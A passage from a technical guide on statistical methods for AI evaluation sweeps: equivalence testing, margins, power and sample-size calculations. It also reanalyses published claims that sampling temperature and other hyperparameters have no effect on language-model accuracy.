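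Even if k has no effect, the five scores won't be equal. Suppose any two arms disagree on 12.6% of the questions, as in the example. The standard error of the difference between two arms is 1.59 points, so each arm contributes 1.59/√2, or 1.12 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of five such values averages 2.33 times this, or about 2.6 points. A team that picks the best and worst arms after the sweep and computes an ordinary interval for their difference will therefore find false effects too often.

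To test whether the arms differ by more than chance would produce, the team first subtracts each arm's average from its scores, which removes any real effect of k. It then repeatedly resamples the questions and records the gap between the highest and lowest arm averages each time. In the example, about 5% of these gaps exceed 4.3 points. An observed gap larger than that is evidence that k matters somewhere in the range. A smaller gap could mean that k has no effect or that its effect is too small for this test to detect.

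To see which effects remain possible, the team needs an interval for each treatment. Separate 95% intervals aren't enough, because the chance that at least one misses grows with their number. Saha and colleagues state this limitation of their own intervals. Simultaneous intervals are wider, so that all of them contain their true values together 95% of the time. One way to compute them is the max-T method:

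1. For each resample, subtract each treatment's observed difference from its resampled difference, ignore the sign, and divide by that treatment's standard error.
2. Save the largest of the four results.
3. Find the 95th percentile of the saved values and use it in place of 1.96 for all four intervals.

This number is about 2.44 if the four differences have equal standard errors and correlations of about 0.5, as they do when every pair of arms disagrees equally often. The interval for k = 16, which was −2.5 to +3.7, then widens to about −3.3 to +4.5. The Šidák correction, which ignores the correlations, would use 2.49. Arawjo recommends Šidák below 100 items because max-T is unreliable with so few, and found that max-T became more accurate than Šidák at around 200 items.

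Simultaneous intervals can still be too narrow. *Cluster on the Subject, Not the Record* (2026), a simulation study of a method for analysing medical data, tested bands that should have contained the true curve at all five points 95% of the time. They did so 88% of the time, and increasing the sample from 300 to 5,000 people didn't help. Other ways of widening the intervals need more resamples. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, allowing for 11 comparisons left only about 23 of 10,000 draws in each tail.

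If the team expects accuracy to rise or fall steadily with k, it can summarise the curve with one slope. The values of k double each time, so each step counts equally. For each question, the slope per doubling is

(2 × score at k = 16 + score at k = 8 − score at k = 2 − 2 × score at k = 1) / 10

The team averages this over the questions and resamples them as before. Under the same assumptions, the standard error is about 0.36 points per doubling. Over the range from 1 to 16, the 95% interval extends about 2.8 points on either side of the estimate, compared with 3.9 for each simultaneous interval. The slope is more precise because all four arms contribute to a single estimate.

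However, the slope can be zero when accuracy peaks in the middle of the range, as it can with retrieval depth. The team should therefore also plan to compare the score at k = 4 with the average of the scores at k = 1 and k = 16. It should choose both summaries before seeing the curve and widen their intervals to allow for two comparisons.

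## Deciding between negligible and unresolved

Increasing k from 4 to 16 raised the assistant's score by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to +3.7. Whether that difference is negligible depends on the margin. The team has to declare the margin before the sweep, because anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin that gives the answer they want.

### Setting the margin

If the team can estimate what errors cost, it can calculate a margin. Suppose that changing k in the live assistant would require $10,000 of testing, that the assistant will answer a million questions before its next redesign, and that each wrong answer costs 50 cents on average, mostly in calls to the help desk. The change then costs 1 cent per question, so it pays for itself only if accuracy rises by at least 1/50, or 2 points. The same calculation applies to a team that already runs k = 16 and is considering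 going back to 4, so the margin is 2 points in both directions. This is stricter than the 3 points the team used to plan its positive control, so it should make the control smaller by swapping the passages on 17 questions instead of 25.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) also allows one margin to be wider than the other. Suppose the twelve extra passages add another half a cent to the cost of each question. Moving from 4 to 16 would then need a gain of 3 points to pay off, while moving from 16 back to 4 would pay off if k = 16 was more than 1 point worse. Neither switch would be worthwhile in the range from −1 to +3. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume from here on that the passages are free.

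When the harm from errors can't be quantified, researchers can set the margin by comparison with a known effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives an example from physiology. A drug halves the force of a muscle, and researchers suspect that it makes the muscle more acidic. Earlier work suggests that pH would have to change by about 0.3 units to cause this loss of force, so they could set a margin of 0.1. If the measured change is inside that margin, acidity alone can't explain the weakness.

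For an AI system, one way to judge whether an effect is negligible is to compare it with the effect of a routine decision. Singh and colleagues found that choosing training problems of medium difficulty raised a small model's accuracy by 0.8 points, and another's by 1.7. The standard method came within half a point of these gains when they doubled its initial learning rate. A developer who wouldn't bother to retune the learning rate has little reason to care about a smaller gain from another change. But people may be wrong to neglect the routine decision. An answer-extraction rule in Singh's software moves accuracy by 33 points, which is a reason to fix the rule rather than to call a 30-point effect of k negligible.

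In medicine, a margin can be based on what patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a margin of 9 mm on a 100 mm back pain scale, chosen because that is the difference at which patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal".

Another approach, which Lakens suggests for psychologists who have no theoretical or practical guide, is to use the smallest margin that the study has enough power to test. For the retrieval assistant, 500 questions would give a margin of about 4.6 points. This approach fits AI evaluations poorly because a team could widen its margin just by running fewer questions.

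### Are margins arbitrary?

Two teams can reasonably choose different margins for the same setting. Tomek and colleagues argue that this subjectivity is not a flaw, because a margin that researchers state and justify is open to criticism. Leaving the margin undeclared doesn't remove the judgement either. In the example, an observed difference must reach about 3.1 points to be statistically significant, and with only 50 questions it would have to reach 9.8 points. Anyone who reads "not significant" as "no effect" is therefore using that threshold as a margin, and it gets wider as the evaluation gets smaller.

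Readers who disagree with the team's margin can apply their own if the team publishes the interval. The team can also show how much the verdict depends on the margin. For k = 16, the result is unresolved at margins of 1, 2 and 3 points and negligible at 4. The team still shouldn't switch to 4 points afterwards, because the 5% error rate holds only for a margin chosen without looking at the result.

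### Two one-sided tests

A significance test looks for evidence against a difference of zero, while an equivalence test looks for evidence against a difference large enough to matter. Since a difference can matter in either direction, the usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests the assumption that the treatment is worse than the baseline by at least the margin m, and the other that it is better by at least m. With an observed difference d and a standard error SE, the two test statistics are

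z₁ = (d + m) / SE

z₂ = (m − d) / SE

The team can claim equivalence at the 5% level only if both are above 1.645.

Lakens applies the procedure to a replication of a psychology experiment. The original study, with 21 people in each group, reported that seeing organic food made people much harsher in their moral judgements. In the replication, the two groups averaged 5.22 and 5.25 on a 7-point scale. The margin was 0.384 points, the size of effect that the original study had only a one-in-three chance of detecting. Both tests were significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.004), so the replication is evidence against any effect that large. An evaluator who rechecks a published claim about a hyperparameter could set the margin the same way.

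TOST gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval lies inside the margin. The first test passes when the interval's lower end, d − 1.645 SE, is above −m, and the second passes when its upper end, d + 1.645 SE, is below +m. The risk of a false claim is 5% rather than 10%, because the true difference can't be both below −m and above +m, so only one of the two tests can be wrong. Requiring the 95% interval to fit inside the margin is a stricter test, with a 2.5% risk. With a bootstrap, the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the saved averages.

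### Where the interval can lie

Lakens compares the 90% interval with the margin and the 95% interval with zero. With a margin of 2 points, an interval can be in six positions relative to zero and the margin, not counting mirror images. This table shows 90% intervals, but the 95% intervals would lead to the same verdicts.

| Interval, in points | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 to +1.1 | Inside the margin, includes zero | Negligible, direction unknown |
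| +0.3 to +1.5 | Inside the margin, above zero | Real but negligible |
| +0.5 to +3.1 | Above zero, crosses +2 | Real, but unresolved whether it matters |
| +2.4 to +5.0 | Entirely above +2 | Matters |
| −1.4 to +3.0 | Includes zero, crosses only +2 | Unresolved, but a loss that matters is unlikely |
| −3.1 to +2.9 | Crosses −2 and +2 | Unresolved in both directions |

Detecting a real but negligible effect usually takes a very large evaluation. If the team tested 20,000 questions and found a gain of 0.8 points, the 95% interval would run from about +0.3 to +1.3. The team should report that k = 16 is slightly better, but not by enough to justify the change. Reporting "no effect" would be false, and "a significant improvement" would suggest that the change is worth making. However, if five settings each offered 0.8 points and the gains were additive, changing all five would gain 4 points,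 so a team with several such settings should also test them together.

Sometimes only one side of the margin matters. A team that wants to use k = 1 because it is faster only has to rule out a loss of 2 points, since it would welcome a gain. It can then run just the first of the two tests.

### The verdict on k = 16

The 90% interval for k = 16 runs from about −2.0 to +3.2. The tests do not rule out a gain of 2 points (p = 0.19) and narrowly fail to rule out a loss of 2 points (p = 0.051), so the result is unresolved. The data are consistent with no difference, but also with a gain large enough to justify the change.

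With this many discordant questions, the sweep could not have shown equivalence. The interval extends 2.6 points on either side of the estimate, so it wouldn't fit inside a 2-point margin even if the two arms scored exactly the same. For it to fit with 500 questions, the discordance rate would have to be below about 7.4%, and it was 12.6%. Rerunning the same questions wouldn't have been enough either, because the interval would still extend about 2.2 points each way even if repeated runs averaged out all the run-to-run noise.

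### The smallest effect the sweep would detect

The minimum detectable effect describes how sensitive an evaluation is to a real difference. To be significant, an observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors further out. This gives

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE

In the example, this is 2.80 × 1.59, or about 4.4 points. If k = 16 really raised accuracy by 2 points, the sweep would have shown a significant difference only about 24% of the time. The nonsignificant result is therefore very weak evidence against an effect of that size.

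Some benchmarks publish this figure. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests for language models, averages it over pairs of nine models. The average ranges from 0.008 on one test to 0.087 on another, so a difference that one test would easily detect could go unnoticed on the other. *MedHELM* presents these averages as evidence that the differences it found between models are significant, but they can't establish that because each difference needs its own interval.

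The minimum detectable effect is mainly useful for planning. Once the results are in, the interval is more informative. Some researchers calculate, after a study, how likely it was to detect the difference they observed, but this "observed power" is only the p-value in another form.

### How many questions equivalence takes

Suppose that k truly has no effect on average. Both tests pass if the observed difference is within m − 1.645 SE of zero. An estimate falls within 1.28 standard errors of the true value 80% of the time, so for 80% power the margin has to equal 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93, standard errors. When the true difference is zero, the standard error is the square root of the discordance rate p divided by the number of questions n. Solving for n gives

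n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × p / m² ≈ 8.56 × p / m²

With p = 0.126 and m = 0.02, the team needs about 2,700 questions. The number is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a 1-point margin would take about 10,800 questions and a 3-point margin about 1,200.

Singh publishes a table of such requirements for well-known benchmarks, using the discordance rates from the audit of compressed models. Singh states that the table assumes a true difference of zero and 80% power, but the formula uses 0.84 where it should use 1.28. When the true difference is zero, using 0.84 leaves a 20% chance that the test fails because the estimate is too high and another 20% chance that it fails because the estimate is too low, so the power is only 60%. In an appendix, Singh explains why 1.645 is the right value for a one-sided test but doesn't discuss the 0.84. Lakens's formula uses 1.28, and his exact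 calculations agree with it.

Multiplying Singh's numbers by about 1.39 gives 80% power. The last column of this table shows the multiplied numbers for a margin of 2 points.

| Benchmark | Median discordance rate | Questions needed, according to Singh | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| HellaSwag | 4.5% | 695 | 960 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
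| WinoGrande | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,960 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

For the retrieval assistant, Singh's formula would give about 1,950 questions for showing equivalence instead of 2,700. With the correction, showing equivalence takes slightly more questions than detecting a difference the size of the margin, the reverse of what Singh concludes. In the example, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power would take about 2,470 questions. Lakens also finds that equivalence tests need slightly larger samples.

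The team shouldn't take its discordance rate from this table, because changing k may affect more or fewer answers than compressing a model. It should measure the rate in a pilot. Even then, 2,700 is a minimum, since it assumes that the true difference is exactly zero. If k = 16 really adds 1 point, the estimate has only 1 point of room before it reaches the margin, and the team needs about 7,800 questions. (In that case 0.84 is the right value, because the estimate is very unlikely to fail on the far side.)

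The team needs even more questions if they come in groups. With ten questions per document and the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, it needs about 5,100 questions from 510 documents. Writing more questions about the 50 documents it already has won't work, because at that correlation 50 documents can never give more information than 500 independent questions would.

Standard power calculators can also lead users to test too few questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which two models score 65% and 60% and their results have a correlation of 0.3. Detecting that gap takes 1,028 shared questions. Three of the five formulas and tools it compares give 736 questions per model for independent samples. A user who then multiplies by one minus the correlation, to allow for pairing, gets 515. This is half the correct number because it includes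 only one model's variance, while the difference between the models depends on both.

Adding questions in small batches after an unresolved result, and stopping as soon as the test passes, makes a false result more likely because each look at the data is another chance of one. Patra and Jha simulated studies with no real effect in which researchers tested for a difference 100 times as the data came in, and 37.6% of the studies produced a false positive. A method designed for continuous checking kept the rate at 2.2%, but such methods require more data. In Kotawala's analysis of a large benchmark, one of them roughly doubled the number of questions needed. The simplest solution for the team is to write 2,700 new questions and analyse them once.

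### Claims about the whole curve

"Retrieval depth is inert from 1 to 16" is a claim about all four treatments, so all four must pass the equivalence test against the baseline. The team doesn't need to correct for running four tests. If the claim is false, at least one treatment differs from the baseline by more than the margin. That treatment has at most a 5% chance of passing its test, so the chance that all four pass is also at most 5%. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test.

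Detecting an effect requires a correction for multiple comparisons (see "Computing the paired bootstrap interval"), because one significant comparison out of four is enough to claim an effect. The equivalence claim can skip the correction only if the team fixes the range of hyperparameter values in advance. If the team runs all four tests and then reports whichever values passed, each test is another chance to make a false claim.

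Requiring every test to pass makes the claim harder to establish. If each of four independent tests had an 80% chance of passing, all four would pass only 41% of the time. The team's actual chance would be somewhat higher because its comparisons share a baseline. To guarantee at least an 80% chance that all four pass, the team can aim for 95% on each comparison, which takes about 4,100 questions if every pair has the same discordance rate. It would need fewer questions for a narrower claim, such as one that covers only k = 2 and k = 8.

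Passing all four tests doesn't show that all values of k are within 2 points of each other. One value could be 1.5 points better than the baseline and another 1.5 points worse, which would put them 3 points apart. A team that wants to tell users they can switch between any two values has to test every pair.

### Gaps too small for a leaderboard to resolve

Public leaderboards rank models by differences of a point or less. Kotawala tested whether the benchmarks have enough questions to detect the gaps shown with 80% power. Among five models on four tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of the 40 pairwise gaps were too small to detect with that power, including all seven gaps of up to 2 points. All 23 gaps above 5 points were large enough. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours in the top ten were too small.

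The MMLU-Pro count rose to 6 when Kotawala allowed for similarities among questions on the same subject. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, which would take 432 independent questions to detect. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects, and allowing for this raised the number needed to 13,621. The size of this correction is uncertain because there are only 14 subjects, and other ways of grouping the questions gave counts between 5 and 9.

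Kotawala calls these gaps "unresolved", meaning only that the benchmark is too small to detect the observed gap reliably. Some are clearly negligible once we declare a margin. For example, the third and fourth models on MMLU-Pro differ by 0.10 points, and detecting a gap that small would take about 34,000 questions. But Kotawala's figures imply a 90% interval of roughly 0 to 0.2 points, far inside a margin of 1 point. The benchmark therefore has more than enough questions to show that the difference is negligible, though too few to show which model is better.

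### Bounds taken from the data

Researchers who haven't declared a margin can still report how large an effect their data rule out. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied how scores for research proposals change when a newer version of a language model replaces an older one as the judge. To test whether differences in factual knowledge explained the change, they gave both versions the same facts. The gap between their scores narrowed by only 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to +0.158. The upper end of the 90% interval was 0.143, so they reported that the data exclude effects of 0.143 or more.

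They call this an exclusion bound. It is the smallest margin that the result would have passed, and they explain that it is not a declaration of equivalence. Every study has an exclusion bound, however noisy the data, whereas a result can fail a declared margin. In the retrieval example, the bound is 3.2 points, and reporting "equivalent within 3.2 points" would make an unresolved result sound like a success. The bound is still useful to readers who have their own margin, since they can check whether the bound is smaller.

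Zhang and Yang also treat a result as inconclusive when its bound is too wide. In an exploratory analysis, notes about a proposal's defects had narrowed the gap between versions by 0.214 standard deviations more than mismatched notes did. A planned replication with another pair of models gave −0.082, with an exclusion bound of 0.427. Zhang and Yang describe the replication as null in the main text, but in an appendix they say to read it as inconclusive. The appendix is right because the interval, from −0.493 to +0.329, includes the original effect of 0.214. They add that effects too small for their bounds to exclude could still accumulate over many rounds of revision.

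### A Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the true difference lies inside the margin. If the team treats all differences as equally plausible beforehand, the data for k = 16 give a 76% probability that the effect is negligible, a 19% probability of a gain above 2 points, and a 5% probability of a loss above 2 points. These numbers may be more helpful than the word "unresolved" to someone who has to decide now. The team still needs a margin, and it should also decide in advance how high the probability must be to call the effect negligible, such as 95%.

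The answer depends on the prior. Suppose the team believes from experience that most settings have small effects, and uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The probability that the effect is negligible then rises to 98%, which would pass. But it was already 95% before the team ran any questions, so most of that confidence comes from the prior. The team should report both probabilities and show the result for at least one other reasonable prior. Patra and Jha note that Bayesian probabilities are only as good as the model and prior behind them, and don't automatically limit the rate of false claims as TOST does.

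A Bayesian analysis that finds no support for an effect doesn't show that the effect is negligible either. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) varied the sampling temperature of two language models on two decision tasks and measured how closely their choices followed a standard theory of rational choice. The analysis supported an effect of temperature in two of the four combinations of model and task. To call the effect negligible in the other two, an evaluator would need to set a margin and show a high probability that the effect lies inside it.

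Another Bayesian tool, the Bayes factor, usually compares a difference of exactly zero with a range of other possible differences. But the team only needs to know whether the effect is small enough to ignore, and an effect of exactly zero is unlikely anyway because changing k alters the prompt and many of the answers.

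## Auditing published claims that a setting does not matter

Most teams never sweep most of their settings. They rely on a paper that found no effect, so they have to judge its flat result from the published numbers. The checks are the same as for a sweep they ran themselves, and many need only a results table and some arithmetic.

### A well-known null result on temperature

In 2024, prompting guides recommended low sampling temperatures for factual tasks and high ones for creative tasks, usually without evidence. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested whether temperature affects accuracy. A language model gives each possible next token k a score l(k), and the temperature τ determines how the scores become probabilities:

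probability of token k = e^(l(k)/τ) / (sum of e^(l(i)/τ) over all tokens i)

If only two tokens are possible and they score 2 and 1, the model always picks the first at a temperature of 0. It picks the first 88% of the time at 0.5, 73% at 1 and 65% at 1.6.

Renze and Guven built multiple-choice exams from ten problem sets in subjects such as science, law, medicine and mathematics. The large exam had 100 questions from each set and the small one had ten. Models answered every question ten times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, so testing one model with one prompt required 11,000 answers on the small exam and 110,000 on the large one. Nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, took the small exam with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 also took it with four other prompts, and was the only model to take the large exam.

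For each curve, they used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares several groups of scores by their ranks. They concluded that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 makes no statistically significant difference to problem solving, and that this appears to hold across models, prompts and subjects. The models are now old, and some newer services ignore the temperature setting, so the finding needs to be tested on a current system before anyone applies it there.

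### What the study did well

Renze and Guven checked that the temperature setting took effect. As temperature rose, a model's repeated answers to the same question became less alike, for every model, prompt and subject they tested. Their flat accuracy curve therefore can't be due to the service ignoring the setting.

They also tested one model, GPT-3.5, at temperatures above 1.0, beyond the range they expected to be safe. Its accuracy began to fall above 1.0 and reached zero at about 1.6, where the text was incoherent. The exam could therefore detect harm, at least for GPT-3.5. But the effect in this positive control was very large, so it doesn't show that the analysis would have detected a loss of 3 points.

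Renze and Guven limited the later sweeps to temperatures up to 1.0 because GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped above that in the first sweep. For GPT-3.5 on the small exam, the flat result is partly due to that choice. The other eight models provide a fresh test, although one of them, Llama 2 7B, did no better than guessing and put 39% of its answers in the wrong format, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

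### Test statistics that are too small

The Kruskal–Wallis test pools the scores from all 11 temperatures, ranks them, and averages the ranks at each temperature. Its statistic, H, measures how far apart those 11 averages are. If temperature has no effect and the groups are independent, H averages 10 (one less than the number of groups) and exceeds 18.3 only 5% of the time. On the small exam, Renze and Guven got these values:

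| Model | H | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.7 | 0.998 |
| Command R+ | 1.8 | 0.998 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0 | 0.996 |
| Mistral Large | 3.1 | 0.980 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 0.978 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.7 | 0.961 |
| GPT-4 | 3.8 | 0.956 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 7.4 | 0.689 |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.1 | 0.072 |

Seven of the nine values are below 4. If the groups were independent, H would be below 4 only about 5% of the time, and seven or more of nine separate tests would give such low values less than once in ten million times. A prompt that told GPT-3.5 to reply with only its chosen answer gave an H of 0.42, and the probability of a value that low is about three in a million.

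Renze and Guven don't comment on these low values. The explanation here is an inference from their published statistics. Every temperature used the same questions, so the groups are correlated, not independent. If the ranks at any two temperatures have a correlation of r, and temperature has no effect, H averages

(11 − 1) × (1 − r)

A correlation of 0.8 would give an average H of 2, similar to GPT-3.5's, and a correlation of 0.96 would give about 0.4. A model whose scores were identical at every temperature would have an H of zero.

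The p-value of 0.998 shows that the test used the wrong amount of noise, so it isn't strong evidence of no effect. The test compared the differences between temperatures with the spread between easy and hard questions, which is the same at every temperature. It should have subtracted the covariance, as with the paired differences in the retrieval example.

The next table shows how much this matters. Each entry is the total fall in accuracy from temperature 0 to 1 that the analysis would detect 80% of the time. The calculation assumes that accuracy falls steadily, that the scores of individual questions have a standard deviation of 45 points, that r is 0.8, and that ranks behave like the scores themselves.

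| Analysis | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kruskal–Wallis, as published | 19 points | 6 points |
| Comparison of all 11 temperatures, paired by question | 8 points | 2.4 points |
| One slope, paired by question | 5 points | 1.7 points |

On the small exam, most models could have lost 10 points between temperatures 0 and 1 without a significant result. But under the same assumptions, an H of 2 means GPT-3.5's average scores at the 11 temperatures had a standard deviation of only about 2 points. The curves were probably quite flat, but the published test can't show how flat.

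The slope does best because it uses the order of the temperatures. The Kruskal–Wallis test ignores order, so shuffling the 11 temperature labels would leave H unchanged. Renze and Guven report that most models showed a gradual, non-significant decrease as the temperature rose. A decline shared by several models is some evidence of an effect, but nine separate tests that ignore order discard that evidence.

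### The large exam and the two exceptions

GPT-3.5's H of 10.4 (p = 0.40) on the large exam is not clear evidence that temperature has no effect. It is close to 10, the average for independent groups, but the groups share questions here too. The same model with the same prompt had an H of only 2.0 on the small exam, and adding questions raises H on average if temperature has an effect, but not otherwise.

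By a rough calculation, there is less than a 1% probability that chance alone would make the second value at least five times the first. The first result that Renze and Guven present as evidence of no effect is therefore weak evidence that temperature changed something. The evidence is weak because the calculation assumes that every pair of temperatures is equally correlated, and because the comparison was chosen after the results were known.

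Renze and Guven also tested the ten subjects separately, with 100 questions each, and found significant differences in two: LSAT-AR, the analytical reasoning part of an American law school admission test (H = 37.9), and SAT-Math, from a college admission test (H = 21.3). Their explanation is that at temperature 0 the model gave nearly the same answer all ten times, so each question scored close to 0 or 10 out of 10, whereas at higher temperatures many questions scored in between. They say the average over all questions stayed similar, so the significant results may not reflect a change in average accuracy.

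This explanation is plausible because the test compares ranks, not averages. Suppose that at temperature 0 a model always gets the same 30 of 100 questions right and the other 70 wrong, while at temperature 1 it gets each question right 30% of the time. Its accuracy is 30% at both temperatures. But if we pick a random question's score from each temperature, the one from temperature 1 is higher 70% of the time, and the Kruskal–Wallis test would find a clear difference. So H can be significant even when accuracy hasn't changed, and a non-significant H isn't a direct test of accuracy either.

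However, the evidence for the explanation is incomplete. Renze and Guven's follow-up, the Dunn–Bonferroni test, compares the average ranks of two temperatures at a time. It can show that temperature 0 differed from the others, but it can't show that average accuracy stayed the same. Renze and Guven judge that by looking at the curves. The shared questions also mean that the results for the other subjects need rechecking. If H should average between 2 and 4 when nothing changes, the values for the ARC science questions (16.4) and the AQUA-RAT algebra problems (10.3) are high as well, even though neither was significant.

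### What a paired reanalysis would need

Renze and Guven published their code and data, so other researchers can redo the analysis without running a model. They would first declare a margin. Then, for each question, they would average the ten attempts at each temperature and subtract the question's average at temperature 0. Finally, they would bootstrap over questions, keeping together law school test questions that share a passage or puzzle, to get simultaneous intervals for the ten differences and an interval for the slope.

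Under the assumptions in the table above, the 90% interval for one difference would be about ±1.5 points on the large exam and ±4.7 points on the small one. On the large exam, GPT-3.5 could therefore pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin if the observed difference was below half a point. The other eight models took only the small exam and would be unlikely to pass even with a 4-point margin, so it is unclear whether the result holds across models.

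Renze and Guven's practical advice needs less evidence than their general claim. They recommend a temperature of 0 for problem solving because it makes results more reproducible without reducing accuracy. To support this advice, a reanalysis only has to show that temperature 0 is not worse than the alternatives by more than the margin. Accuracy mostly drifted down as the temperature rose, so the data may well show this for these models and questions.

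The advice may not carry over to other tasks. Renze and Guven cite studies in which temperature affected results on code generation and an engineering exam. They also suggest that multiple-choice questions may have limited the effect.

### A later study on olympiad problems

Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested a newer kind of model on questions without answer options. They gave Grok 4.1, a model from xAI, 39 problems from AMO-Bench, a set of original mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They varied the temperature, the prompt, and whether the model reasoned at length before answering, which made 16 configurations with one answer per problem in each. With reasoning on, the model solved this many of the 39 problems:

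| Temperature | Plain prompt | "Solve this step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 23 |

Salah and Muneer conclude that the best temperature depends on the prompt, and recommend 0.4 to 0.7 with a plain prompt. That choice solved two more problems than temperature 0. They report no intervals or tests, but the totals show that the evidence is weak. With the same prompt, no two temperatures differ by more than three problems. Even if one temperature solved three extra problems and lost none, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.25, and any other way of pairing the answers would give a higher one. If eight problems were solved at one temperature but not the other, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±14 points around it.

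Their most striking number has the same problem. They report that reasoning multiplied accuracy by 6 at temperature 0 and by 14.3 at temperature 1. Over both prompts, correct answers with reasoning barely changed, from 42 of 78 to 43 of 78. Correct answers without reasoning fell from 7 to 3, and dividing by such a small number makes the ratio jump. The benefit of reasoning rose from 45 to 51 percentage points, a difference of five answers.

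Grading had a larger effect than temperature. Automatic grading gave an overall accuracy of 22–24%, and checking all 624 answers by hand raised it to 29–32%. The best and worst temperatures were 2.6 points apart overall. The researchers used the model through a gateway, and the accuracies can't show whether the temperature setting reached the model. Repeated answers to the same problem would help show whether it did, and would also give a rerun floor.

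Salah and Muneer suggest that Renze and Guven may have hidden interactions by averaging over prompts, but Renze and Guven reported all five prompts separately for GPT-3.5. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the later study's results are compatible with both no effect of temperature and a large one. The later study does raise a good reason to test reasoning models separately, which is that DeepSeek recommends temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 for its R1 model, partly to prevent endless repetition. If newer models tend to repeat themselves at temperature 0, that setting could be harmful for them even though it was the safest for the 2024 models.

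### Flat sweeps from 2026

Papers that introduce a new method often include a sweep of its settings, to show that it works without careful tuning. Four papers from 2026 do this with very different amounts of evidence:

- Long, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise*, modify the standard architecture of language models to track how reliable each piece of input is, and test it mainly on product and film recommendations.
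- Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, train models on several kinds of input, such as sound and video, and boost the training signal for whichever kind the model has learned less from.
- Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, train language models on puzzles whose difficulty adjusts to the model.
- Meng, Zhao and Run (2026), in *AdaKP*, choose which hints to show a language model while it learns to solve mathematics problems.

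| Sweep | Training runs per value | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues, seven settings | 10 seeds | Standard deviation |
| Vo and colleagues, three settings | 1 seed | None |
| Vo and colleagues, boost strength | 5 seeds | Standard deviation, p-values |
| Xu and colleagues, three settings | One score per value | None |
| Meng and colleagues, five settings | 1 seed | One run can't show it |

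**Ten seeds.** Long and colleagues varied seven settings one at a time on a dataset of beauty products. The score was the share of users whose top ten recommendations included the right product. They report that four settings had "zero measurable effect" and that the other three were worth tuning, with effects of about 0.5% to 1% of the score. They don't state a margin.

In their main experiments, the score on this dataset was 0.0890, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 between seeds. If the sweep was equally noisy and the comparisons were unpaired, then with ten seeds per value, the difference between two values has a standard error of about 0.45% of the score. The sweep would miss a true effect of 1% more than four times in ten, and an effect of 0.5% more than four times in five. The four "flat" settings could therefore matter as much as the three worth tuning, or as much as the whole method,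 which improved the score on this dataset by 1.0%. The sweep is still good evidence against effects much larger than 1%, which is enough for many users.

Long and colleagues conclude that the defaults transfer to new datasets, which is more than their sweep shows. They mention the same flat pattern on a film dataset but give no figures. Two of the four settings are only starting values, and Long and colleagues attribute the flat curves to training reaching the same solution from any starting value. If so, the result may not hold for a much shorter training run.

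Vo and colleagues varied how often their method checks which input is lagging, from every training step to every 100 steps. On a test of recognising emotions in 744 video clips, accuracy stayed between 70.83% and 71.64%, a difference of six clips. They call this single-seed sweep illustrative and warn against interpreting trends smaller than about 1.5 points. However, they also describe their default as sitting in a "flat plateau".

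Another experiment in the paper shows how little can be learned from one seed. To measure the effect of the boost itself, the researchers compared runs with and without it on the same test, using 15 seeds. The difference for a single seed ranged from −1.9 to +6.5 points. The average was 2.3 points after five seeds, 2.1 after ten and 1.6 after fifteen, with a final 95% interval from 0.6 to 2.6. The researchers chose to stop at 15 seeds before running the last five, so the results from those five didn't influence when they stopped. They estimate that five seeds had a 38% chance of detecting an effect this large.

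Using the same seeds in both arms made the differences slightly noisier than separate seeds would have, because the arms' published scores have a correlation of about −0.4. With 15 seeds, that negative correlation could be due to chance.

Vo and colleagues also varied the strength of the boost from 0.25 to 1.5 on two sentiment-recognition tests, with five seeds per value. They conclude that a stronger boost neither helps nor harms, but they write in the caption of the same table that five seeds can't resolve the differences. The caption is right about one of the tests, CH-SIMS, a Chinese dataset. Accuracy there was 0.88 points lower at the highest strength than at the lowest. The published p-value of 0.169 implies a 95% interval for this difference from about −2.3 to +0.6 points, so a substantial loss remains possible.

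On the other test, CMU-MOSI, the five averages lie within 0.06 points of each other, which is less than half an answer on 686 test items. The standard deviation between seeds is about 0.8 points, so five independent averages would typically spread over about 0.8 points. As in the temperature study, the differences are too small for the runs to be independent. Runs with the same seed must have produced nearly the same result whatever the strength of the boost.

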